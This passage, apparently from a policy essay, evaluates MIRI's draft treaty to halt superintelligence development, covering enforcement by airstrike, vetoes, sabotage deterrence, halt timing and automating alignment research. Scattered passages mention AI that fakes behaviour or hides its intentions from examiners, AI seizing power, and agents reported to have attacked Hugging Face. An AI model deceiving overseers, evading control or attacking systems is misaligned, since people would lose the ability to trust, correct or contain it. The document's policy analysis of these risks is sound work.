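- Members may not use it to annex or permanently occupy territory, change a regime or take resources.
- The attacker must publicly explain its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.
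- It must stop once the threat is gone.

Other members promise not to treat an action that meets these conditions as aggression or retaliate against it. The council reviews every action afterwards and can punish a member that used force without good reason.

The first condition for an airstrike is easier to meet than it sounds, because the treaty presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits aims at superintelligence. Sixteen rented H100s could reach the 10^24 FLOP cap for about $840,000. A company in a non-member country that did this would meet the condition, although a strike would clearly be disproportionate.

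The legal basis for using force is also weak. The drafters rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Lawyers have long disputed whether that right covers pre-emptive attacks, and training a model is very different from firing a missile. The treaty's members also can't waive the rights of a country that never joined.

Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack, which destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it obstructed weapons inspectors. These cases show that governments do use force against technology they consider dangerous. But neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, and after North Korea tested one in 2006, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions rather than using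 force.

### Leaving the agreement

A member may withdraw under Article XV if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. It must give 12 months' notice and give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines under the council's supervision. The notice period is ordinary for a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days and the Outer Space Treaty requires a year. The drafters acknowledge that giving up the hardware goes beyond the historical withdrawal rules they could easily find.

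A state that has withdrawn from the treaty can still face Protective Actions if it works towards superintelligence. Withdrawing therefore mostly lets a state stop taking part in the treaty's institutions, while the main prohibition still applies, backed by force. This makes sense if failure with a superintelligence is final, because leaving doesn't make a country's project any less dangerous to everyone else. But it also gives a government that worries about being trapped a good reason not to join.

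The article also works badly for the two states it most needs to restrain. The November draft doesn't suspend a council member that has given notice, so if China announced that it was leaving, it would keep its veto for the next 12 months, including over where its own chips should go. The drafters mention a stronger option in which both countries install kill switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters. Suspending a departing member's veto would be simpler, and the drafters should probably do that either way.

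### The 2023 TIME essay

Yudkowsky had asked for most of this two and a half years earlier. On 29 March 2023, TIME published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky's response to an open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky thought the pause would be better than nothing but too little, and so didn't sign the letter.

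The essay called on governments to shut down the large chip clusters and training runs, cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as methods improved. Governments would track every AI chip sold and make no exceptions for their own militaries. If a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, the essay said, governments should fear a war less than a violation of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

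Another passage, quoted in Pirate Wires' hostile commentary *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, said governments should make preventing extinction by AI "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange" and be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs. Some readers thought this meant using nuclear weapons first. Yudkowsky replied that it meant conventional strikes, which governments must be willing to carry out even if the other country threatened nuclear retaliation. The threat of a strike wouldn't deter a country that expected them to back down.

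MIRI's drafts still allow airstrikes but add conditions and a review. Their articles don't rank AI above nuclear war, though a footnote says a superintelligence built by a non-member would be "comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange".

### War, pretexts and the two vetoes

The obvious objection is that a strike on an American or Chinese data centre would be an attack on a nuclear power. Non-members haven't promised not to retaliate, and a member's promise would help only if that member agreed that the strike had met all the conditions, which it probably wouldn't.

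MIRI replies that a government that understands the threat may attack a rival's AI project with or without a treaty. The agreement gives governments other things to try first, such as inspections and a quick way to raise complaints. This argument has some merit, because two countries with inspectors in each other's data centres are less likely to go to war over a mistaken guess.

But the treaty would also create new reasons to fight, because a 10^25 FLOP training run, which is ordinary business today, could become grounds for an attack. The treaty's overall effect on the risk of war depends on whether countries mostly comply. If they do, the treaty removes a dangerous source of suspicion, but otherwise members have to choose between using force and admitting that their threat was empty.

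A second objection is that a government could use Article XII as a pretext. The United States justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq largely with claims about weapons that did not exist. Similar claims about AI would be even harder to check from outside, because a building full of chips looks much the same whether it is training a model or running a chatbot. Taiwan would be especially exposed, because China could accuse a Taiwanese company of hiding a forbidden project and begin seizing chip shipments.

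The drafters wrote the conditions down partly to prevent such abuse. A member can file a complaint about a misused Protective Action, and the public statement gives other countries something specific to dispute. But the review comes after the attack, and an attacker on the council can veto any finding against itself. These safeguards would therefore restrain Brazil or France much better than they would restrain the United States or China.

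The vetoes cause another problem when one of the two founders cheats. Suppose American intelligence finds good evidence of a secret Chinese training run. China can block the inspection, the finding of a violation, and any demand for extra monitoring or the surrender of chips, but it can't block unilateral sanctions, sabotage or an airstrike, which don't need a vote. So the treaty makes it hard to take moderate collective steps against a founder while leaving the most dangerous step available. That is a serious flaw, and the opposite of what the drafters wanted when they made force a last resort.

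Barring the accused from voting wouldn't solve this while the council has two members, since the accuser would be the only judge. It might work with a few more members that both sides trusted. Alternatively, the two founders could keep control of the rules through their council, while a larger panel decided by majority whether a violation had occurred. Neither founder would then judge its own case. Washington and Beijing would still be hard to persuade, but this would be easier for them to accept than the September council, which could have outvoted them on everything.

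### Whether the treaty would concentrate power

Governments would have to gather chips into monitored sites, approve training runs and keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, but they argue that the current path is much worse. If a private company builds an aligned superintelligence, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight and perhaps no way to remove them.

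This reply is most convincing to people who expect alignment to succeed. Somebody can use a superintelligence to become a dictator only if it obeys them, and MIRI's drafters think that with current methods it probably wouldn't. They think the AI would most likely take power itself, leaving no human dictator to fear. So someone who shares their pessimism should support the treaty mainly to prevent extinction, and may still worry about what it would do to civil liberties in the meantime.

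The drafters also compare the treaty with an unregulated race, which is the weakest alternative. If it worked, a licensing system with public oversight could reduce the danger of a private takeover without a decades-long halt. The drafters reject such systems on the grounds that no regulator knows how to align a superintelligence. That is a good reason if the concern is extinction, but it doesn't show that a halt would be better for political freedom.

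The drafters suggest safeguards such as narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries. They point out that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, restricts exports of sensitive technology and limits the publication of nuclear research. These precedents make the treaty's powers less unusual, but they don't show that governments would use those powers well. The treaty would also apply to countries without independent courts or a free press, where governments could easily use their duty to monitor researchers as an excuse to monitor critics.

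The November draft would also concentrate power internationally, by giving Washington and Beijing the final say over who could buy chipmaking machines, how many AI chips the world made, and what research was legal anywhere. Other countries would have to trust them not to use this control to protect their own companies. The drafters could reduce that risk by giving other members some votes on economic questions, such as access to permitted computing, while leaving the safety limits to the council.

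### Deterrence by sabotage without a treaty

Governments could also threaten each other's AI projects without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with covert operations and cyberattacks and, if necessary, attack data centres or their power supply. The paper also recommends ways to keep the standoff stable, such as building data centres far from cities.

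As Delaney explains in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, MAIM rests on the fear that a rival with superintelligence would threaten other great powers' security and survival. It doesn't depend on the premise that alignment must work on the first try. A Chinese leader who was sure an American superintelligence would obey Washington would have more reason to sabotage it.

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis connects MAIM to Yudkowsky's TIME essay. Both assume that outsiders can recognise and interrupt dangerous AI progress, and that doing so will hold off smarter-than-human AI. Recognising dangerous progress is harder without a treaty, because there are no inspectors and no agreed limit. One government might see a big training run as routine while another sees it as the start of a bid for world domination. MIRI's cap is crude, but it would give governments a limit they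 all know.

Critics also doubt that governments would act in time. Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Delaney and Abecassis argue that powerful states may lack the foresight to consider aggressive measures against a rival that is racing ahead. In AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply that national security officials will understand the stakes. They expect the most alarm when a state lets AI systems design their own successors with little human oversight. Even that state's allies would then have reason to worry that it might lose control.

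MIRI's position on deterrence isn't entirely consistent. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that some powerful actors are too attracted by the promise of superintelligence to be deterred, so other countries have to make building it impossible. Yet the notes to Article XII describe deterrence as core to the agreement and say it should work even on actors who wrongly think superintelligence would benefit them. The second view seems more plausible. A leader who doesn't believe in the danger may still decide not to spend $100 billion on a data centre that somebody is likely to destroy.

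*The Coalition* compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Hitler. The comparison shows that governments with deep grievances can work together against a shared threat. But of the seven alliances the paper lists, the longest lasted ten years and most lasted less than six, while MIRI wants an agreement that can last for decades. The Allies could also see Hitler's army, whereas members of this agreement might gradually stop believing in the threat, because a successful halt would prevent the event that could prove it was real.

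The treaty and MAIM can be combined, since Article XII is in effect a MAIM threat governed by rules. MAIM could also come first and give governments a reason to negotiate. If American and Chinese leaders both expected the other side to sabotage any attempt to build superintelligence, they would lose little by promising not to try, and might save a lot of money. But they could go to war before reaching that agreement.

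### The Harrises' interviews with arms control negotiators

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the security company Gladstone AI, interviewed leading arms control negotiators in 2026 and published the results as *Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty*. Jeremie Harris told the podcaster Liron Shapira that a treaty was a "non-starter" because two-thirds of the US Senate would have to ratify it. He added that the United States doesn't yet have the technology to verify with confidence that China has stopped.

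A president could avoid the Senate vote by making a political commitment that isn't legally binding, as Barack Obama did with the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. But the next president could abandon it, as Donald Trump did in 2018. Senate approval would be hard to get but quite valuable for an agreement that has to last for decades. Congress would probably also have to pass laws before the government could ban private training runs or restrict research.

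Others with experience of such talks describe distrust on both sides. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's former national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times in 2026 that China naturally sees American proposals to limit a technology as "a trap". Dodge and Hochberg argued the same year for NIPP, an American defence think tank, that a treaty would instead trap America, because American companies would obey it while China cheated. Better inspections could partly address both complaints, but they could do little about the fear that a deal would lock in the other side's lead.

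The Harrises expect an AI disaster with a large death toll to change this. Jeremie Harris's example is a month-long blackout that affects 93 million people and kills two million. After such a disaster, they expect Trump and Xi Jinping to meet directly and negotiate a slowdown, and they want the United States to have its enforcement tools ready.

History gives some support to the idea that a crisis could speed up a treaty. American and Soviet negotiators spent nine years, on and off, on the START treaty. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* notes that the two countries signed a hotline agreement and the Limited Test Ban Treaty within nine months of the Cuban Missile Crisis, after years without any substantive result. Those agreements were simple, though. The test ban left out underground explosions, which were the hardest to detect from abroad.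 A crisis might produce a hotline and a few easily checked limits much sooner than a treaty like MIRI's, which has fifteen articles.

Someone who accepts the first-try premise can't rely on a survivable disaster to prompt a treaty, because the first failure bad enough to frighten both presidents might kill everyone. That is a reason to work on the treaty and its inspections now, even if the negotiators are right that governments won't sign anything yet.

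The Harrises also disagree with Yudkowsky about how openly to discuss force. When Shapira asked whether governments should have bombs ready for rogue data centres, Jeremie Harris replied that "certain things don't have to be said". MIRI's drafters concede that an agreement could leave the threat of force implicit, as many agreements do. They state it explicitly because a clear threat deters better and because written conditions make abuse harder. Governments would find a treaty easier to sign under the Harrises' approach, since few leaders want to explain to voters why they have authorised foreign airstrikes on their own country. A sensible compromise would be to put the inspections and sanctions in the treaty and discuss the military threat in private.

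### When a strike would be less dangerous than the project

If, as claimed, one developer anywhere is enough to cause the catastrophe, the treaty's halt has to extend beyond its members' borders. MIRI adds that a partial halt could make things worse, because the careful countries would stop while the reckless ones continued. These arguments give members a strong reason to keep chips away from non-members and press them to join, but they don't show that members should bomb anyone.

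To justify a strike, a government has to believe that the project is more dangerous than the attack. Suppose a rogue project has a 10% chance of producing a superintelligence if nobody interferes. A strike would certainly stop it but has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war, which would be half as bad as extinction. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much depends on the premise. The expected harm from the strike is then 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5% of the harm of extinction.

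Someone who is 95% sure that a superintelligence would kill everyone puts the risk of leaving the project alone at 0.10 × 0.95, or 9.5%, and should favour the strike. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance puts that risk at 1% and should oppose the strike. On these assumptions, striking and leaving the project alone are equally risky when the chance that a superintelligence kills everyone is 25%. If the strike had only a 50% chance of stopping the project, this break-even point would rise to 50%.

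So the 10% risk of extinction that Scher and colleagues use to argue for a halt may not justify using force to uphold it. But a rogue project would probably be hurried and secretive, so even someone who trusts careful developers to learn from weaker systems might think it was very dangerous. People also disagree about how much worse extinction is than nuclear war. A war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild, while extinction would also prevent all future generations. If a nuclear war were only a hundredth as bad as extinction, the expected harm from a strike would fall to the equivalent of a 0.05% risk of extinction, and even someone who put the risk from AI at 10% would favour the strike.

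The risk of nuclear war also grows with each strike. If each strike had an independent 5% chance of starting a nuclear war, ten strikes would have about a 40% chance of starting at least one. If a treaty has to last for decades, its threats must therefore almost always work without being carried out. MIRI recognises that members may also give up on the treaty and start racing for superintelligence themselves if they aren't sure they can stop a country that is already doing so.

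The drafters could reduce the danger by setting the threshold for military force above the cap on training. A run slightly above the cap is very unlikely to produce a superintelligence, so it should lead to inspections and sanctions. Members could reserve military action for projects larger than any already completed without catastrophe, and lower that threshold if methods improve. A 10^24 FLOP run would still be illegal, but it would not be grounds for war.

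## When the halt would begin and what would end it

MIRI's November 2025 draft has no end date, and its drafters want it to take effect as soon as governments will sign. A government would want to know why it shouldn't wait until AI looks more dangerous, and how to tell when development could restart.

### The case for stopping early

Since nobody can predict when a dangerous ability will appear, a government that waits for clear signs of danger may wait too long. Scher and colleagues also want the halt to begin before a dangerous model exists, because a ban on training doesn't restrict a model that somebody has already trained. Governments would have to guard that model's weights and supervise every use of it for as long as the halt lasted.

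The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model, from state hazard, the danger of having the current one in the world. A halt removes step hazard, but state hazard continues. If state hazard is h per month, the chance of a catastrophe within n months is 1 − e^(−hn). Suppose the models that exist when a halt begins carry a state hazard of 0.1% a month, a figure invented for illustration. The chance of a catastrophe over ten years is then 11% (1 − e^(−0.12)). A halt that has to last longer should therefore start when models are weaker.

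By this standard, governments have already waited too long to get the full benefit of a halt. Scher and colleagues wanted the halt to begin before AI could do much of the work of AI research. By August 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research. In 2025, Scher and colleagues also thought that large secret state-run AI facilities probably didn't exist yet, but that some governments might build them once they understood what was at stake.

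In a note to the September draft, If Anyone Builds It advises governments not to put off deciding whether to stop AI development, though some might prefer to build the means first and decide later. Its reason is that the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand" and may not become much clearer before it is too late.

Stopping early is politically risky, though. Bostrom (2026) warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that if a pause comes too soon, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another one when it would help. This is a good argument against using up public support on a six-month pause. It is weaker against a halt that stays in force, because governments would only have to keep that support rather than win it again.

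### The six stages

Appendix C of the November draft describes a slower route. The drafters call it a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration. They promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections, and both countries start tracking chips.
2. Officials set up secure lines of communication. Every year, each government confidentially tells the other what its most consequential AI systems can do and where its data centres are. Each also gives notice of major training runs.
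3. The two governments negotiate binding limits and test ways of checking how chips are used.
4. The full treaty takes effect and the halt begins.
5. Researchers and governments work on alignment, misuse, economic disruption and the concentration of power.
6. The world builds superintelligence, using what it learned in stage five.

The appendix gives no dates, and developers could keep training larger models throughout the first three stages, which is hard to reconcile with the case for stopping early. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would be 125 times bigger after three years of talks.

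The drafters can fairly answer that governments won't sign the whole treaty today, so if they don't move slowly, they realistically won't move at all. But the two governments could freeze the size of the largest runs in stage two, when they start giving each other notice. A freeze at 10^27 FLOP would be much easier to check than a cap at 10^24, because a 10^27 FLOP run would occupy 100,000 H100s for about four months even at full rated speed.

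### Conditions for lifting the halt

Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for ending the restrictions:

- a strong alignment field that has been solving problems successfully for years
- an established consensus that its methods would work on a superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
- a globally monitored development project that proceeds with due caution

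World leaders might also want progress on unemployment, the concentration of power and the risk of war. Scher and colleagues expect such progress would take years even if alignment turned out to be easy.

These conditions appear in the paper but not in the treaty's articles. Legally, the halt would end when the Executive Council agreed to end it. The council has to hold a review conference every three years, but the conference doesn't have to consider any particular test. Since the United States and China can each veto a change, either could keep the halt going after the other thought the conditions had been met.

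The consensus condition is the hardest to apply, because experts already disagree widely about the risk. Requiring nearly everyone to agree would let a few determined sceptics prolong the halt indefinitely, but requiring only a majority would let governments impatient to restart fill the panel with experts who favour restarting.

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* also warns that if developers had to prove a system safe, they might be unable to do so for decades without an incredible breakthrough in interpretability (the study of how models work inside). An AI might hide its intentions even under close examination. MIRI's conditions require less than proof, so they are easier to meet but also easier to interpret loosely. Governments could reduce both problems by agreeing at the start on specific tests and on who would judge the results.

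The halt might also end before anyone meets the conditions. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may eventually have to compare the risk of a secret project with the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

### Whether a record of success could show that the next step is safe

MIRI's first condition conflicts with the belief that makes MIRI want a halt. Suppose researchers try their methods on 30 alignment problems and succeed every time. If the methods failed 10% of the time, the chance of 30 successes would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. The record would be good evidence that the methods fail less than 10% of the time, provided the next problem is like the previous 30.

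Someone who fully accepts the first-try premise can't treat a record of 30 such problems as enough to end the halt, however many years it covers, because all 30 would involve systems too weak to defeat humanity.

The best reply is that researchers could use the halt to find other kinds of evidence. Engineers can trust a bridge longer than any before it because they understand the forces involved, not just because earlier bridges stayed up. A good theory of alignment might explain why a method should keep working as a system becomes more capable. In an interview that Tom Reed wrote up in 2026, the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving argued that experiments on frontier models can only provide evidence from systems weaker than a superintelligence, and that theory has to supply the rest.

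Interpretability could help too. If researchers could reliably read a model's goals from its weights, they wouldn't have to infer them from behaviour that the model might be faking. But the same research could also help people build much more efficient models. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* (If Anyone Builds It) predicts that people will understand models well enough to do that long before they understand them well enough to align them.

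Yudkowsky and Soares would rather use biotechnology to make human researchers much more intelligent. They hope for scientists who would never predict that a project will finish on time unless it will, and who might therefore get alignment right on the first try. This fits the premise better than waiting for a record of successful alignment, because such people could prove themselves in other fields. For example, if they repeatedly built new kinds of spacecraft that worked on the first flight, others would have some reason to trust them with AI.

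But it would be slow. If the genetic methods took ten years to develop and the first children started work at 25, the halt would have lasted 35 years by then. Ordinary politicians would also have to decide whether to believe them.

### What alignment researchers could still do

The training caps would allow much alignment research. Theoretical work needs little computing power, and examining a model's weights doesn't count as training, so researchers could study existing models of any size if the owners let them.

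They could also retrain models to find out how bad behaviour starts and whether a fix lasts. A model with 100 billion weights needs about 6 × 10^11 FLOP for each token of training. The post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP therefore allows about 170 billion tokens, of which researchers could use the first 17 billion without asking permission. That is probably plenty for most alignment experiments, and Article IV lets officials exempt safety evaluations that need more.

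Researchers couldn't try their methods on models much stronger than those that existed when the halt began. But within that range, they could measure how well lessons from weaker models carry over to stronger ones. A team could develop a method using only models trained with less than 10^22 FLOP, write down how it expected the method to perform on a 2026 frontier model trained with perhaps 100,000 times as much, and then run the test once.

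If predictions like these kept failing, ending the halt on the basis of successes with weak systems would be reckless. If they kept coming true, the claim that lessons carry over poorly would look less convincing. No such test could cover the final step to an AI able to defeat humanity, but at present both sides are mostly guessing about the earlier steps too.

### Leaving alignment research to AI

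Many people expect that a short pause would be enough because AI systems could do most of the alignment research. Bostrom thinks the best time to pause is after developers have built an AGI but before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then examine the system itself, test it under restrictions and use it to speed up their own work. In his model, safety research advances very rapidly for weeks or months, then fairly fast for about a year, and then brings diminishing returns. Under many of his assumptions, developers should reach AGI quickly and then wait a few months to a few years, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

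Carlsmith makes a more detailed case in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He thinks much alignment research is ordinary experimental science, which people are fairly good at judging. Conceptual research is harder to check, since people can do little except think about it. He hopes that AIs doing the experimental work could help test the AIs that do the conceptual work. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he adds that AI could also improve risk assessment and governance, giving safety its own feedback loop as AI gets better.

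The safety loop might still be slower than the capabilities loop. In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a commenter pointed out that capabilities researchers can always recover from a failure and try again, while alignment researchers may not get the chance. If so, capabilities research may be easier to automate, however hard anyone works on automating alignment.

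The AI Futures Project's 2026 proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, would slow development instead of stopping it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan aims to delay superintelligence until 2040. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, the team says it is counting on many years of work with roughly human-level AIs. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, people would hand safety research to the least capable AIs that could do it.

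MIRI's drafters would halt development before AIs could automate alignment research, because they doubt that early AIs of this kind could solve alignment quickly or that anyone could trust them. They also note that no company has published a detailed plan for automating this research, and that OpenAI disbanded the team it set up to do it. They concede that such a plan might work if developers were far more careful than they are today, but consider it an irresponsible gamble.

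Yudkowsky and Soares add that human scientists have made little progress on the problem in seventy years, so an AI would have to be very smart to solve it. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, a critical review of their book, questions whether progress in AI safety has been this slow.

Gan calculated what a short pause could achieve if the optimists are right. The scenario uses the AI Futures Project's estimates, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if one lab takes 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost everything. To keep the danger near 1% a month, safety research has to make the final model 57 times less dangerous, which means halving the danger about 5.8 times. If the lab put all its computing into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months.

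In one version, the lab does safety research first and then repeats its original development schedule with a smaller share of its growing computing power, leaving the rest for more safety work. Even if the research is only just productive enough for this plan to meet its targets, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. Customers lose about 13% of the value they would have got from the lab's services over five years.

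These results depend on knowledge from today's models also protecting people from later ones, and Gan notes that if that knowledge loses value, research must be more productive for the plan to work. If only half of the 5.8 halvings carried over to the final model, it would be about 7.5 times less dangerous instead of 57 times. Most of the disagreement between MIRI and people who want a short pause is about how much carries over.

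A halt that began in late 2026 would partly combine the two approaches. The treaty would let people keep using existing models, and some of these can already do useful research, so alignment researchers could use them for years without training anything stronger. Inspectors would have to distinguish that work from forbidden research, but governments would learn how much AI can contribute before deciding whether to build more capable systems.

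### Whether a halt would store up a sudden jump

Critics also object that the progress postponed by a halt would arrive all at once when the halt ended. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* describes the usual version of this objection, called hardware overhang. If governments banned progress in AI abilities for five years while chips kept improving, developers could train far larger models as soon as the ban ended. The piece looked for similar jumps in other technologies and found none. That is some evidence against the objection, but a global ban on AI progress would be so unusual that history may be a poor guide.

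The size of the jump depends on what the halt covers. Suppose governments stopped only large training runs, while the stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year and methods became three times as efficient each year. After five years, developers would have 2.5^5 ≈ 98 times as many chips and methods 3^5 = 243 times as efficient, which together are worth nearly 24,000 times as much computing. MIRI's treaty would also restrict chip growth and progress in methods. If it held chip growth to 10% a year and efficiency gains to 20%, the five-year increase would be about fourfold. These rates are invented, but they show why someone who worries about overhang should prefer MIRI's broad halt to a ban on training alone.

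Even under MIRI's treaty, existing chips could do training runs at least a thousand times larger than the 10^24 FLOP cap as soon as the cap was lifted. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks whether governments would lift their limits gradually or suddenly, and whether developers would then catch up with the old trend or only resume their old pace. In a planned ending, the council could raise the cap tenfold at a time and test the new models before each further increase. MIRI's condition of a single monitored project would also help, because developers would not be racing each other.

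The halt cannot end gradually if the treaty collapses. *Plan A by AI 2040* discusses a "dry tinder" problem, in which a deal breaks down and leads to a much faster and more dangerous race than if there had been no deal. It argues that speed may not be a major cause of the danger, and that the outcome would also depend on how much people had learned about alignment while the deal held.

This objection should trouble optimists more than pessimists. Optimists expect to learn a lot from each new generation of AI, and they would lose those lessons if development went through several generations in a few months. Pessimists have less to lose because they think the lessons wouldn't help.

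### A worked example of how long to wait

Waiting gives researchers more time but also gives a secret project more time to succeed. The simple model below, in which all the numbers are invented, shows how the two effects balance.

Each year of the halt has a 2% chance of a breakout, in which a secret project builds a superintelligence. The chance of at least one breakout is then 1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18% over ten years and 33% over twenty. An optimist and a pessimist agree on these odds but disagree about the risk of catastrophe when somebody builds a superintelligence.

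| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if the world builds it now | 10% | 90% |
| Risk if it waits 10 years without a breakout | 5% | 70% |
| Risk if it waits 20 years without a breakout | 4% | 50% |
| Risk if a breakout happens | 20% | 95% |
| **Total risk with a 10-year halt** | **7.7%** | **75%** |
| **Total risk with a 20-year halt** | **9.3%** | **65%** |

For the optimist, the total risk of a ten-year halt is 0.18 × 20% + 0.82 × 5%, or about 7.7%. The optimist should choose ten years, because a second decade would add little safety but much more exposure to secret projects. The pessimist should choose twenty, since even a breakout would be only slightly worse than building superintelligence today.

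The preferred length also depends on how well inspectors do their job. With the same risks, the optimist would prefer twenty years to ten if the yearly chance of a breakout were below about 0.6%. The pessimist would switch to ten only if that chance were above about 5.7%. Better inspections could therefore bring their preferred lengths closer together even if they never agreed about alignment.

The pessimist's numbers hold only if waiting greatly reduces the risk, which the first-try premise doesn't guarantee. If theory and interpretability achieved almost nothing, the risk without a breakout might still be 88% after ten years and 86% after twenty. The total would then be about 89% for either halt, barely below the 90% from building now. This pessimist would reject both lengths and want the halt to continue until researchers found a better approach. After thirty years without a deliberate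 attempt, the total risk would be about 43%, all of it from breakouts.

The world would still face other dangers during a halt. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that a safe superintelligence could reduce most of them, so delay tends to lower total risk only if AI is dangerous compared with other threats, such as engineered diseases. If those threats added a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, the optimist's total would be about 8.7% for a ten-year halt and 11% for a twenty-year one, making the longer halt worse than no halt.

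### What people would give up

The treaty would preserve many of AI's benefits, because Article VIII permits narrow work in fields such as medicine and climate science. Insilico Medicine, for example, used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it has already tested in patients, and companies could continue such work during a halt. More capable AI also wouldn't remove every delay in medicine, since, as Bostrom notes, many new treatments must go through extensive clinical trials.

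The larger loss would be in general research ability, because the treaty would stop developers from improving models that can help with many sciences. If it had taken effect in November 2025, OpenAI couldn't legally have trained GPT-6 Astra. If a treaty were signed now, scientists could keep using that model but wouldn't get its successors.

Irving thinks the economy could keep growing during a pause because society is far from making full use of existing models. That seems right for the first few years, but it becomes less reassuring the longer the halt lasts.

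Bostrom is most concerned about deaths, since about 170,000 people die every day and he thinks a superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. In his simplest comparison, people have 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, if it doesn't kill everyone. Building it immediately then increases life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. When he allows for safety research, the best choice in his model is usually some delay if the initial risk is high, but most often less than ten years.

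The same concern changes the optimist's choice in the worked example. At today's death rate, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year halt and 1.24 billion during a twenty-year one. The table shows the expected deaths, including those from an AI catastrophe. It counts only the eight billion people alive today and assumes that a successful superintelligence would end all deaths immediately, which favours haste about as much as any assumption could.

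| | Build now | 10-year halt | 20-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.8 billion | 1.2 billion | 1.9 billion |
| Pessimist | 7.2 billion | 6.1 billion | 5.6 billion |

By this count, the optimist shouldn't wait at all, while the pessimist should still wait twenty years. But Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of the calculation. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in the present circumstances. Someone who gives future generations much weight has reason to accept hundreds of millions of early deaths to reduce the risk of extinction from 10% to 7.7%, though that choice would be very hard to defend to the people dying.

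## What supporters of compute controls propose without the first-try premise

If researchers learn a lot from each generation of AI, slowing the next one gives them more time to use what they have learned. People who think this way usually call for pacing, or slowing frontier development without stopping it. Others want governments to ban superintelligence for reasons that include jobs, civil liberties and national security as well as extinction. Few in either group ask for anything like MIRI's limit on training compute.

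### The July 2026 letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development, in which AI does much of the research. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 a day later in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and the programmer Simon Willison gave 1,324 by 2 August. Almost 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with about 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. Amodei and Pachocki signed, and their companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed the letter.

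The signatories wanted the means to slow down, because each company and country is under pressure not to do so alone. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know whether or when a slowdown might be necessary, but that failing to plan for one would be negligent.

This is close to the Off Switch that Barnett and Scher proposed in 2025, without the Halt they also proposed. The signatories can postpone the decision if they expect to recognise when a slowdown becomes necessary. MIRI's drafters don't expect any clear signal, so they want governments to build the switch and use it.

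### Amodei's plan for an American law

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because researchers could not learn much about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026, he thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models. He believed developers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them even a year or two more before models reached critical levels of capability, and if they spent that time on alignment. His position is almost the opposite of Yudkowsky's view that lessons from weaker systems carry over too poorly.

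Amodei had become more worried because AI was speeding up AI research and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. People could recover from that and change course. But he also expected the possible damage to keep growing as AI became more capable, so his approach depends on governments reacting to an early failure before a much bigger one happens.

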